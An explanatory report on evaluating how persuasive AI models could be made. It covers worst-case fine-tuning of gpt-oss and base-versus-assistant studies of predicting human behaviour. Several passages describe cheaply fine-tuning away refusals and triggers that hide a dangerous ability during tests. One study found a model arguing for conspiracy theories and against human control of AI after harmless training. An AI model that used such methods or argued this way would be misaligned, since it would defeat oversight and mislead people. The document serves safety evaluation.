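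The Llama experiment gives a hint of such damage. Although the multiple-choice scores held up, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on open-ended chemistry questions fell from 18% to 8% after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because the largest models stayed level or improved and Bowen and colleagues don't put much trust in the open-ended scores. But persuasion is open-ended work, and a test that only checks factual knowledge could miss a loss of skill in writing or conversation. Some reluctance may also remain. Anthropic describes the version in its campaign test as having "reduced harmlessness training", so it may still have had some.

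An evaluator could check for both problems using Bowen and colleagues' definition, under which a version without safeguards should do at least as well as the released model wherever refusals don't arise. The evaluator could ask both versions either to persuade people to give blood, or to run an honest campaign to raise voter turnout. If the helpful-only version does worse on these tasks, its score on the harmful task is probably too low as well.

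This check would not catch a weakness that the two versions share. The helpful-only model, like the released model, has learned from example answers and human preferences. The results of Shapira and colleagues suggest that this training may teach a model how people ought to behave at the expense of how they do behave. If so, removing the refusals would not correct the problem. Both versions might predict that a frightened customer will weigh the evidence, and write a letter suited to a more sensible reader. An attacker who had the base model could train it on real sales conversations instead, and neither version's score would show what that attacker could achieve.

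## The case for testing the base model and what fine-tuning can make of it

Once someone else has a copy of a model's weights, the developer can no longer control how they modify or use it. Some developers publish their weights, others may have theirs stolen, and an employee may misuse a copy inside the company. Anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, so testing the released model reveals little about the danger. The developer needs to know how persuasive or manipulative a model someone could make from the weights, and the most direct way to find out is to make such a model and test it.

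The base model matters here because it is the raw material for every later version, including versions whose post-training differs from the developer's.

OpenAI accepts much of this argument for models whose weights it publishes. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI cannot add safeguards or withdraw access after such a release. It concludes that a rigorous risk assessment should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious user could make, including fine-tuning.

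### Who starts from which checkpoint

Attackers differ in what they have to begin with and in how much of it they can change.

| Who | Checkpoint they start from | What they can change | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The released model, behind its filters | The wording of requests and any settings on offer | Filter, monitor, close accounts, update the model |
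| Customer of a fine-tuning service | A post-trained model that stays on the developer's servers | The weights, indirectly, by supplying training examples | Check the examples, test the result, moderate its use |
| Holder of open weights | Whatever the developer published, usually a post-trained model and sometimes the base model too | Weights, instructions, tools and filters | Almost nothing |
| Thief | Whichever files they reached, most likely the released checkpoint | Weights, instructions, tools and filters | Almost nothing after the theft |
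| Insider | Possibly any saved copy, including base and helpful-only models | Anything their access allows, or everything if they copy the weights | Restrict and log access |

A thief who takes the weights of a released model gets the post-trained checkpoint, as does anyone who downloads gpt-oss. A base-model test is direct evidence of what these people could do with the model only if they can reverse the post-training. It is also direct evidence when the base model itself is published or stolen. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the base versions of Olmo 3, for example, and an insider or a thorough thief might get old checkpoints from a company's archive.

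Archived copies of a model can be dangerous before any release. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developing a powerful model and using it inside the company can already put the public at risk. It therefore recommends testing earlier rather than testing more just before launch.

A fine-tuning service is an in-between case, because the developer keeps the weights but lets customers influence them. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the usual defenses: filtering the customer's training data, testing the resulting model and moderating its output. A determined customer may get past the first two. The training examples can look innocent, and the model can behave well in tests and reveal a dangerous ability only when given a trigger the customer knows.

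Removing a model's refusals costs little. In an early experiment, researchers writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI spent 20 cents on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to override many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. The altered model also became more willing to help with kinds of harm not covered in the training examples, so the training had probably weakened a general reluctance rather than taught the model anything new. Services may have improved their checks since then. For open-weight models, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) still describes safeguards as brittle and easy to bypass, and warns that the gap between safeguarded and helpful-only versions is growing.

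Customers can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can remove safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful, and that most well-meaning developers probably don't realize this. The size of the effect is less certain. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that earlier experiments used a few, seemingly random settings. They want researchers to fine-tune for a specific skill and then measure how safety changes. For persuasion, that could mean training a model until it is a measurably better sales assistant, then checking whether it has also become more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

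### When the base model is the better starting point

The quantity that a worst-case test tries to estimate can be written as

W(c, b) = the highest persuasiveness anyone can reach by training checkpoint c on budget b.

Nobody can observe W directly. An evaluator tries several kinds of training and keeps the best result, which is a lower bound on W.

With an unlimited budget, W is at least as high for the base model as for the released one, because an attacker could repeat the developer's post-training and continue from there. With a small budget, W may well be higher for the released model, which can already follow instructions, hold a conversation and reason through a problem. An attacker who starts from the base model has to train those skills into it without the developer's data or experience. Most attackers who could choose would therefore probably start from the released model and remove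 its refusals.

For someone who wants to use a model to manipulate people, the base model would be the better choice only if post-training had damaged an ability that matters for persuasion and that they couldn't easily restore. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can stop a model from refusing, but it may not restore the model's ability to predict accurately how a frightened or greedy customer will behave.

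### Adler's argument for testing specialized versions

Steven Adler led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. He recalls in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that these covered, among other things, whether ChatGPT could persuade people to vote a certain way. After leaving the company, he argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that developers don't test versions they have trained specifically for a dangerous task, and so underestimate how capable someone could make the model at it. His example is bioweapon design. The equivalent for persuasion would be a model trained on successful sales or fundraising conversations.

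According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, and its public reports gave little sign that it was doing so. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, supports him. It reports that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. For instance, the safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

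OpenAI then narrowed the commitment. In the first version of its framework for severe risks, it had explained its choice of risk categories partly by noting that fine-tuning may bring out a model's abilities better. The April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, but mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when the company will release the weights. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document.

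OpenAI's rule makes sense if the only people who can retrain a model are those the company gives the weights to. It doesn't cover people who steal the weights, which the company relies on security to prevent, and it doesn't clearly cover customers of the fine-tuning service. Under the framework, opening a model to fine-tuning can require a new assessment, but the framework doesn't specify that the assessment must include a fine-tuned model.

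One reader of Adler's post on the forum LessWrong had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, and had warned colleagues then that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. Almost three years later, this reader was surprised and sad that fine-tuning was still not the norm. Another reader pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because outsiders later build better scaffolding, the programs and tools that help a model complete a task.

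Adler mostly agreed with the second reader, but replied that companies sometimes have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test even those. This is a good answer, because a developer should still test the specialized models it has, even though it can't test ones that nobody has built.

Scaffolding can matter as much as training. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Adler recalled that GPT-3.5 often failed tasks because it misplaced brackets in structured data, an error that a simple program could have corrected. Similarly, a model might do poorly on a persuasion test only because it has no record of what a customer said last week, which a file of notes could fix.

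OpenAI defends its testing on practical grounds. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, says the company has struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI points out that no standard requires fine-tuning. Specialized tests need custom data, extra training and outside experts, and testers who had six months for GPT-4 had only days for o3. Adler's proposal would add to this work for every dangerous ability. It also doesn't specifically favor the base model, because fine-tuning a finished assistant may well produce the most capable specialized model.

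### OpenAI's worst-case study left out persuasion

Four months after revising its framework, OpenAI published the kind of test that Adler had asked for. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They did not test persuasion. By then, OpenAI's framework tracked only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the researchers left out self-improvement because the model was far from the danger level.

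OpenAI had dropped persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would rely instead on usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and on monitoring for misuse. An AI safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. But OpenAI can't monitor people who run gpt-oss on their own computers, so the reasoning is weakest for the models on which it ran its worst-case study. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the revision, adds that people might be unable to stop harmful persuasion once it had begun, because they would already have been persuaded not to stop it.

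The study is still the best available guide to how a worst-case persuasion test might work. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, the means to collect specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but too few resources to build a comparable model from scratch. They started from a nearly finished checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model rather than the base model, since that is roughly what a downloader gets. One round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests such as a hard science quiz. The researchers then trained it either on biology and web browsing or on hacking challenges.

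On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts, though it fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Retraining barely helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the tests and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that more hacking practice did not fix. In both fields, the retrained models were on the whole no better than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below its threshold for high risk.

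The large gain in biology came partly from removing refusals that had hidden an existing ability, and partly from better browsing and added skill. Persuasion probably resembles both biology and hacking in part. Where a released model refuses to promote violence, retraining should make it try far more often, as it did with GPT-4o. Where the model already argues freely, as most do on ordinary political questions, there are no refusals to remove, so any gain in persuasiveness would have to come from new skill. Hackenburg and colleagues made conversational models more persuasive by training them specifically to persuade, so persuasion may have more room for improvement than hacking did.

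A persuasion version of the study would be harder to run. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A hacking challenge provides one automatically, because the model either finds the hidden code or doesn't, but scoring a persuasive message requires measuring whether it changed somebody's mind. Researchers could train against a simulated person, but the model might learn to exploit the simulation's quirks without getting better at persuading real people. Some attackers would have better data than the researchers, such as a fraud ring that knows which messages led to payments or an advertiser that knows which led to sales. A laboratory could therefore underestimate the worst case even if it had far more computing power than these attackers.

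Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the maximum even in their own subjects, because their training data was limited and their scaffolding was simple. OpenAI had three outside parties, including METR, review the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

### Harmful persuasion from harmless training

*Emergent Persuasion*, the experiment with a small Qwen model, looked for unintended harm, whereas the gpt-oss study tested what an attacker could do on purpose. The researchers trained the Qwen model on about 1,000 short arguments about everyday claims. They first removed all 280 arguments in the original collection that used falsehoods, so that the model would learn only from factual arguments on benign subjects. After training, they ran a version of FAR.AI's test without the instruction to persuade.

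In a separate experiment, they trained the same model on replies written in the voice of a stereotypical villain. The table gives the share of conversations in which each version argued for the harmful belief in its first reply.

| Kind of topic | Before training | After harmless persuasion | After villainous replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
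| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Training on the harmless examples also raised the rate of persuasion attempts on harmless opinions from 59% to 72%, but barely changed the rate on controversial issues. The model seems to have learned a general habit of taking a side, which it sometimes applied to terrible causes. Before training, it agreed with a simulated user who called kidnapping and torture wrong. Afterward, it conceded that they were illegal and immoral but suggested they might sometimes be necessary.

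The researchers also tried to change the model's behavior without training it, by adding patterns linked to traits such as flattery or malice to its internal activity as it wrote. This made no consistent difference and left attempts on plainly harmful topics at zero; only changing the weights had a clear effect.

The increase on conspiracy theories is large enough to take seriously. The result for plainly harmful acts is much weaker, because 4% is about four topics out of 100 and the study used one small model and one set of persuasion data. The test also counted attempts, not successes. The study's "base model", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through instruction tuning, so the results are evidence about what fine-tuning can do to a finished assistant rather than to a raw pretrained model.

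It matters most for the customer of a fine-tuning service. A company that wants a better sales assistant could easily assemble similar data, and a filter for harmful examples would find none. The training also took little compute, with no run lasting more than about four hours on a single graphics processor.

### How much weight a worst case deserves

Critics of worst-case testing can reply that few attackers have the money or skill of the one OpenAI imagined. That is a fair point about making a model much better at persuasion, which may take specialized data, experiments with real audiences and people who know how to train a large model. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. But the reply is a poor one if the worry is that attackers will make a model willing to persuade people of harmful things, because doing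 that is cheap.

With open weights, however, only one capable person has to do the fine-tuning, because others can download the result. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. A developer should therefore estimate how hard an attack would be for the most capable person likely to share a modified model, rather than for the typical propagandist.

Another reply concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. If a propagandist can download an equally persuasive model today, another one changes little. This reasoning helped OpenAI decide to publish gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model without malicious training scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues hadn't put the rival models through that training, so they probably understated how dangerous those models could become, and thus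 overstated what gpt-oss added. They didn't compare the models on persuasion, so the study doesn't show whether gpt-oss added much risk there.

Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness of marginal risk themselves. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, each 3% more persuasive than the last. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but the tenth model is about 34% more persuasive than the model that came before the first (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Adler describes a similar pressure inside OpenAI, where if a rival allowed some use without a safeguard, that became a reason to consider allowing it too. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

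The most serious limitation is that a worst case contains no information about likelihood. Roughly,

expected harm ≈ chance that the weights get out × chance that someone builds the harmful version × people it reaches × average effect on each.

A worst-case test measures how persuasive a model can be made, but not how likely outsiders are to obtain its weights or how many people they would reach with it. For a closed model under good security, the chance that outsiders obtain the weights may be very small, and a very high score would then be a reason to guard the weights rather than to withhold the product. For an open release, that chance is 100%. The number of people reached is uncertain in both cases.

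A worst-case test is most useful to a developer about to publish weights, because it can't take them back. But a reassuring result becomes less reliable with time. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since tools and methods keep improving. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can retrain the same weights today with techniques its testers didn't have. A developer therefore needs a wide margin between the worst case it has measured and the level it would consider unacceptable.

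## Does post-training hide knowledge of how people behave?

The case for starting from the base model depends largely on whether post-training makes a model worse at predicting what people will do. In two large studies from 2026, base models predicted behavior better than their post-trained versions, by a wide margin in one study and a narrow margin in the other. There is less evidence on whether post-training erases knowledge of how people behave or only keeps it out of the model's answers.

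### Predicting players in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models from 23 families. Each pair had a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. Both models in a pair predicted the same 10,050 decisions people had made in four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. In negotiation, they haggle over the price of an item. The third kind is the persuasion game. The fourth consists of two classic games played for ten rounds: the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, and the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

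In the persuasion game, the seller earns money from every sale, even of a bad product, and so has a reason to lie. With only one round, the buyer would do best to ignore the seller's message. Over 20 rounds, though, the buyer sees how earlier promises turned out, and a seller with a record of lying may lose sales.

The sellers were language models, but the human buyers didn't know this and saw only a name such as "Alice". The 3,180 buying decisions are real responses to machine-written sales talk, so the game is fairly close to the kind of AI persuasion people worry about.

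The researchers took each model's predictions from the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers. They scored the predictions by how well they correlated with the real decisions, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the predictions were useless. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games (the first four rows of the table).

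| Setting | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Persuasion game | 32 | 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Persuasion game, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

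The gap between base and post-trained models was much larger in bargaining than in the persuasion game. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions. The post-trained version had a correlation of −0.27, so it tended to predict a yes where people said no. In the persuasion game, the correlation fell after post-training from 0.33 to 0.24 for Qwen2.5-32B, for example, and from 0.38 to 0.31 for Yi-1.5-34B. No base or post-trained model reached 0.4 in that game, so even the best predicted buyers' decisions rather poorly.

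The persuasion result also depends on which model pairs are counted. Shapira and colleagues included a pair only if both models put at least 80% of their probability on the permitted answers and at least one of them reached a correlation of 0.3. In the persuasion game, only 36 of the 120 pairs qualified, including none of the eight Llama pairs. In four of those eight, the post-trained model was slightly ahead, but neither version reached 0.3. Without the correlation requirement, the base models' lead shrinks from 32–4 to 35–17. If the models must also put 90% of their probability on the permitted answers, it becomes 31–2. Base models stayed ahead at every setting the researchers tried, but anyone quoting the 8-to-1 ratio for persuasion should know that it varies widely with these criteria.

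Shapira and colleagues put the probability of getting such a lopsided result by chance across all the repeated games at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, but they are not, because 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models, some pairs share a base model, and the same pair can count in several games. Even so, chance is a very poor explanation for a lead this large across so many model families.

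Base models still won about five times as often as post-trained models when both received the same prompt format, whether plain text or chat. Format had been a more plausible explanation for the gap because each model had received the one it normally works with, plain text for base models and chat for post-trained ones. The researchers also tried other wordings, ten of which produced enough usable answers, and base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across those ten. One wording told the model to predict what a human participant had decided, an important check because an assistant might otherwise play the game itself and give its own choice. Base models won 105 comparisons to 3 with that wording.

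These rewordings covered only bargaining and negotiation, because none produced a valid pair in the persuasion game. The version with short-term buyers produced no valid pairs either, so the persuasion result depends on one wording and on buyers who could see the full history of play.

In the persuasion results, base models won 29–2 when the seller knew the product's quality, but only 32–14 when the seller did not. A seller can lie about quality only if it knows the truth, so post-training may most impair a model's ability to predict how people react to someone who might be deceiving them. With so few pairs, this is only a hint, but a manipulative model would need to predict these reactions.

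### Where post-trained models predict better

In the first round, before the players have any history with each other, post-trained models did better than base models, but their lead is statistically clear only in bargaining and could easily be chance in negotiation and persuasion. From the second round on, base models led 82–4 in bargaining, 56–1 in negotiation and 31–8 in persuasion.

Shapira and colleagues then tested two settings with no history. In a set of 2,416 games that people played only once, with about 93,000 decisions, post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14 and led in all 12 types of game. In a set of 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1), they won 62 comparisons to 28.

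The researchers attribute the pattern to the difference between normative accounts of behavior, which describe how people ought to choose, and descriptive ones, which describe how they do choose. Post-training rewards answers that people approve of, which pushes a model towards the normative account. This helps the model predict choices in a simple game played once, where people stay fairly close to that account. After several rounds, people start to hold grudges, return favors and bluff, so a model that predicts sensible, polite behavior gets their choices wrong.

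Some evidence from the one-shot games supports this. People's choices in these games correlated at 0.62 with the game-theoretic equilibrium, the set of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Post-trained models were closer to the equilibrium than base models, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28. But the researchers also list correlations between individual models and people in these games, and these are close to zero and never above 0.16. They don't explain the low correlations, which make the 57–14 result hard to rely on because it may compare models that could barely predict people's choices.

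The lottery result is more reliable, since many models reached correlations of 0.5 to 0.8. Post-training helped some weak predictors a lot, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 0.19 to 0.67. It did less for strong ones, and Qwen2-72B, the best base model on this test, fell from 0.81 to 0.72. Perhaps instruction tuning mainly taught the weaker models to understand the question. If so, the reversal on lotteries comes partly from better instruction following, and is only partly a sign that people choose lotteries as a textbook would recommend.

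Research on assistants alone also finds a bias towards textbook behavior. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles. The study defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value (average payoff). People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule, while GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 when it reasoned step by step. The study included no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the bias. Models could have learned the bias during pretraining from edited books and articles, which contain fewer mistakes than people make in life.

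### Twenty-six million answers from psychology experiments

The second large study covers far more kinds of behavior and finds a much smaller effect. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people decide whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. In others, they learn which of several slot machines pays best, judge moral dilemmas or try to spot phishing emails.

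Each transcript contains a participant's whole session. The researchers measured the probability a model gave to each response the person actually made, and converted it into a loss, −ln(probability). A probability of 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss a great deal. A lower average loss means better prediction.

The comparison between a base model and its post-trained version uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0 means no difference, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average across experiments, the post-trained versions were worse by 0.11 after instruction tuning, 0.14 after reasoning training and 0.07 after training to handle images.

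These effects are small. If the losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly drawn loss from the base model would be lower than one from the post-trained model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The finding is credible because it is consistent across models. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families and at nearly every size.

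The average gap also differs between fields. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, it was largest in experiments on language, at 0.18, followed by reasoning at 0.12, and smallest in economic games, at 0.06. This makes it harder to use both studies as evidence about persuasion, because economic games are the part of Psych-201 closest to bargaining and selling.

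The mix of games may be part of the explanation. Shapira and colleagues found base models ahead in the ten-round games and behind in the one-shot games. Psych-201 includes both sets of games, so the two results could partly cancel out in its average. Because the studies share these games, they are also not fully independent. The large gaps in bargaining and negotiation come from games outside Psych-201, and another group still needs to confirm them.

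Binz and colleagues found that the gap has grown with each generation of Qwen models. For instruction-tuned versions, it averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same period. One developer's models are not enough to establish a general trend, and we can't tell from the study which change in Qwen's post-training was responsible. But if the gap has also grown in other developers' models, tests on older models will understate the difference between a base model and an assistant today.

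The researchers also checked whether post-trained models were merely overconfident. Suppose 60% of people choose the left-hand slot machine. A model that gives that choice a 95% probability will have a high loss, even though it correctly identifies the more popular machine. Such overconfidence wouldn't reduce the number of correct guesses, but post-trained models also guessed right less often on experiments with a fixed set of answers. Overconfidence may contribute to the gap, but it can't be the whole cause.

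They also preceded each transcript with an interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and sometimes medical diagnoses and answers to questionnaires. This hardly changed the predictions, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02. Base models gained no more than assistants did, so post-training doesn't explain why the details didn't help. They didn't help even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. This is mildly reassuring about tailored manipulation, such as a swindler giving a model a customer's profile. But someone's age and schooling may be very useful for choosing a sales pitch even if they hardly help predict a choice between slot machines.

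Neither study measured persuasion, so they don't show whether better prediction makes a model more persuasive. Both used models with downloadable weights, because the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't release base versions. Neither included a helpful-only model, so they don't show whether such a model shares the released version's weakness.

### How preference training shifts a prediction

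Preference training could produce this pattern through a simple piece of mathematics. The training raises the reward that a model's answers earn, while a penalty discourages it from moving too far from the old model. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so the model barely changes when β is large and shifts heavily towards the highest-reward answers when β is small.

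Suppose people accept a certain kind of offer 60% of the time, and the base model correctly gives "accept" a probability of 0.60. Raters like agreeable answers, so "accept" gets 2 points more reward than "refuse", and β is 1. The base model's odds of "accept" are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Training multiplies these odds by exp(2), or about 7.39, raising them to 11.1, a probability of about 0.92.

The expected loss shows the cost. Before training it is

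−0.6 ln(0.60) − 0.4 ln(0.40) ≈ 0.67,

and after training it is

−0.6 ln(0.92) − 0.4 ln(0.08) ≈ 1.05.

The model still picks the more common answer, but the 40% of people who refuse now surprise it badly.

The same shift can improve a prediction. If people accepted the offer 90% of the time and the base model still predicted 0.60, training would reduce the expected loss from 0.55 to 0.33. With these numbers, the shift helps whenever more than about 79% of people accept. This fits the reversals Shapira and colleagues found, since a push towards approved behavior helps where most people behave in the approved way.

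But training that raised every prediction equally would not explain their main result. They scored models by correlation, which depends mostly on whether a model gives higher probabilities in the cases where people are more likely to say yes. An equal increase would not change that order, so training must raise some predictions more than others to reverse it.

Suppose 80% of buyers buy again from a seller who has been honest, and 30% from one who has just cheated them. A base model predicts both figures correctly. Raters have no preference between replies in the first case, but in the second they favor a forgiving reply by 3 points. With β = 1, post-training raises the prediction for cheated buyers from 30% to about 90% and leaves the other at 80%, so the model now expects cheated buyers to be more willing to buy again. A similar effect may explain the negative correlations in bargaining,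 but nobody has measured the rewards needed to confirm this.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, work out when preference training leaves human behavior intact. If the old model already matches people, the reward must be the same for every answer, in which case the training teaches nothing. If the old model is wrong, the reward has to supply exactly the missing correction:

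reward = β × ln(human probability / old probability) + a constant.

In the example with 90% acceptance, the perfect advantage for "accept" would have been about 1.8 points, so the 2 points it received were nearly right, but only by luck. Yuan and colleagues looked for such a correction in three public collections of human preferences. People were only slightly more likely to prefer the more human-like answers, and this link vanished or reversed when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

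They also trained two small assistants on answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and Stack Exchange. One version gave every answer equal weight, and another gave popular answers more weight. The second version came closer to what voters liked, but gave less probability to new human answers than the first did. That probability also fell when they favored unpopular answers, and in all 40 runs in which they shuffled the weights at random. The drop evidently comes from favoring some human answers over others, whatever the reason for favoring them.

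The formula describes the best possible result of preference training, which real training only approaches, and it doesn't cover instruction tuning. Raters also judge what an assistant says to them, not its forecasts of what a suspicious buyer will do. The formula can therefore explain the two large studies only if a habit the model learned in conversation carries over into its predictions about other people. That is plausible and consistent with the games, but it is an inference.

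Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used models to simulate groups of people and measured how much the individuals in each group differed. No model produced as much variety as real people show, and models with preference training generally produced less than those with only instruction tuning. This suggests that preference training has an effect beyond that of instruction tuning. A model that simulates people as too similar will be poor at predicting how unusual customers behave.

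### Hidden or lost?

Knowledge is hidden if a different question or a little training brings it out again, and lost if the model would have to relearn it from new data about people. The difference matters to a developer because a thief who takes a released model could easily recover hidden knowledge, but would need either the base model or a good dataset of human behavior to restore lost knowledge.

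Under the formula, anyone who knew the rewards could recover the original probabilities, provided none had fallen to zero. Dividing by exp(reward / β) would turn 0.92 back into 0.60. Real training is not guaranteed to be reversible, because it adjusts billions of weights that the model also uses for other things, and no one has a list of the rewards to undo.

Shapira and colleagues argue that knowledge of how people behave survives post-training. If post-training had simply damaged the models, they say, it should have made them worse everywhere, but the models improved on lotteries and one-shot games. These reversals are good evidence against general damage but weaker evidence that this particular knowledge survives, because a model could get better at lotteries while losing its knowledge of grudges.

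Changing how the model answers provides stronger evidence. Both large studies took predictions from the model's next-token probabilities. That suits a base model, which learned to imitate text by people, but an assistant's next token may reflect what it would say itself. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked assistants to state percentages, such as the share of people who would divert a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with two. The assistants did much better this way than when their token probabilities were used.

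SimBench combines 20 sets of survey questions and experiments. A score of 100 means a model's percentages match people's exactly, and 0 means they are no better than an equal split between the options. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 when asked to state percentages, while its base version scored 13.3 based on token probabilities. For OLMo-2-32B, the post-trained version scored 19.8 and the base version 15.9. Post-trained models above about 10 billion parameters generally beat their base models, while many smaller ones did worse. An evaluator who used only token probabilities would have missed much of the larger post-trained models' ability to predict people's answers.

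This doesn't overturn the results from the repeated games. Every question in SimBench stands alone, without a history of broken promises, and assistants had the advantage in such settings in the games too. Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agree and hurt on questions where they are divided. They traced this to tuned models following the task better but spreading their probability less widely. SimBench doesn't test whether an assistant could state the percentage of buyers who would trust a seller after two lies, which would be useful to know.

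*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of statistics about real populations. In every model family, the instruction-tuned versions did as well as or better than their base models. On some tasks the score rose from zero, probably because the base model had failed to answer in a usable form. Knowing how common a habit is in a population is different from predicting what one person will do next, but a manipulator could use both.

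Asking for percentages doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues asked assistants what share of people would choose each gamble, the answers were only slightly less rational than their predictions for individuals. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people were. The model evidently could produce less rational predictions but didn't when asked about humans. That looks like hidden knowledge, although a general tendency to make monkeys less rational would give the same result without any insight into people.

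The remaining evidence comes from further training. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101. This dataset, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201, contains more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. The training counted only the participants' responses, so that the model learned to predict people rather than repeat instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

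Centaur's average loss on participants outside its training data was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. This is a reduction of about a quarter, but Cohen's d is only 0.20 because the loss varies so much between responses. The small effects of post-training in Psych-201 could likewise correspond to a noticeable drop in accuracy.

Centaur also improved on kinds of experiment that were absent from its training. Binz and colleagues estimate this gain at d = 0.28 on new tasks in Psych-201, which is larger than the average harm from any type of post-training they studied. The standard error is 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be between about 0.08 and 0.48. Model size may also matter. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Centaur paper, reports that a smaller model with the same training did well on familiar experiments but generalized less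 reliably to new ones.

This shows that post-training need not make a model worse at predicting people and, with the right data, can make it better. It is weaker evidence that post-training only hides an assistant's knowledge, because Centaur began as a base model and had no assistant training to undo. Its new weights are 0.15% of 70 billion, or about 100 million numbers, which is enough to learn a good deal from 10 million choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the project, recommends examining the training data closely before interpreting such a model's performance.

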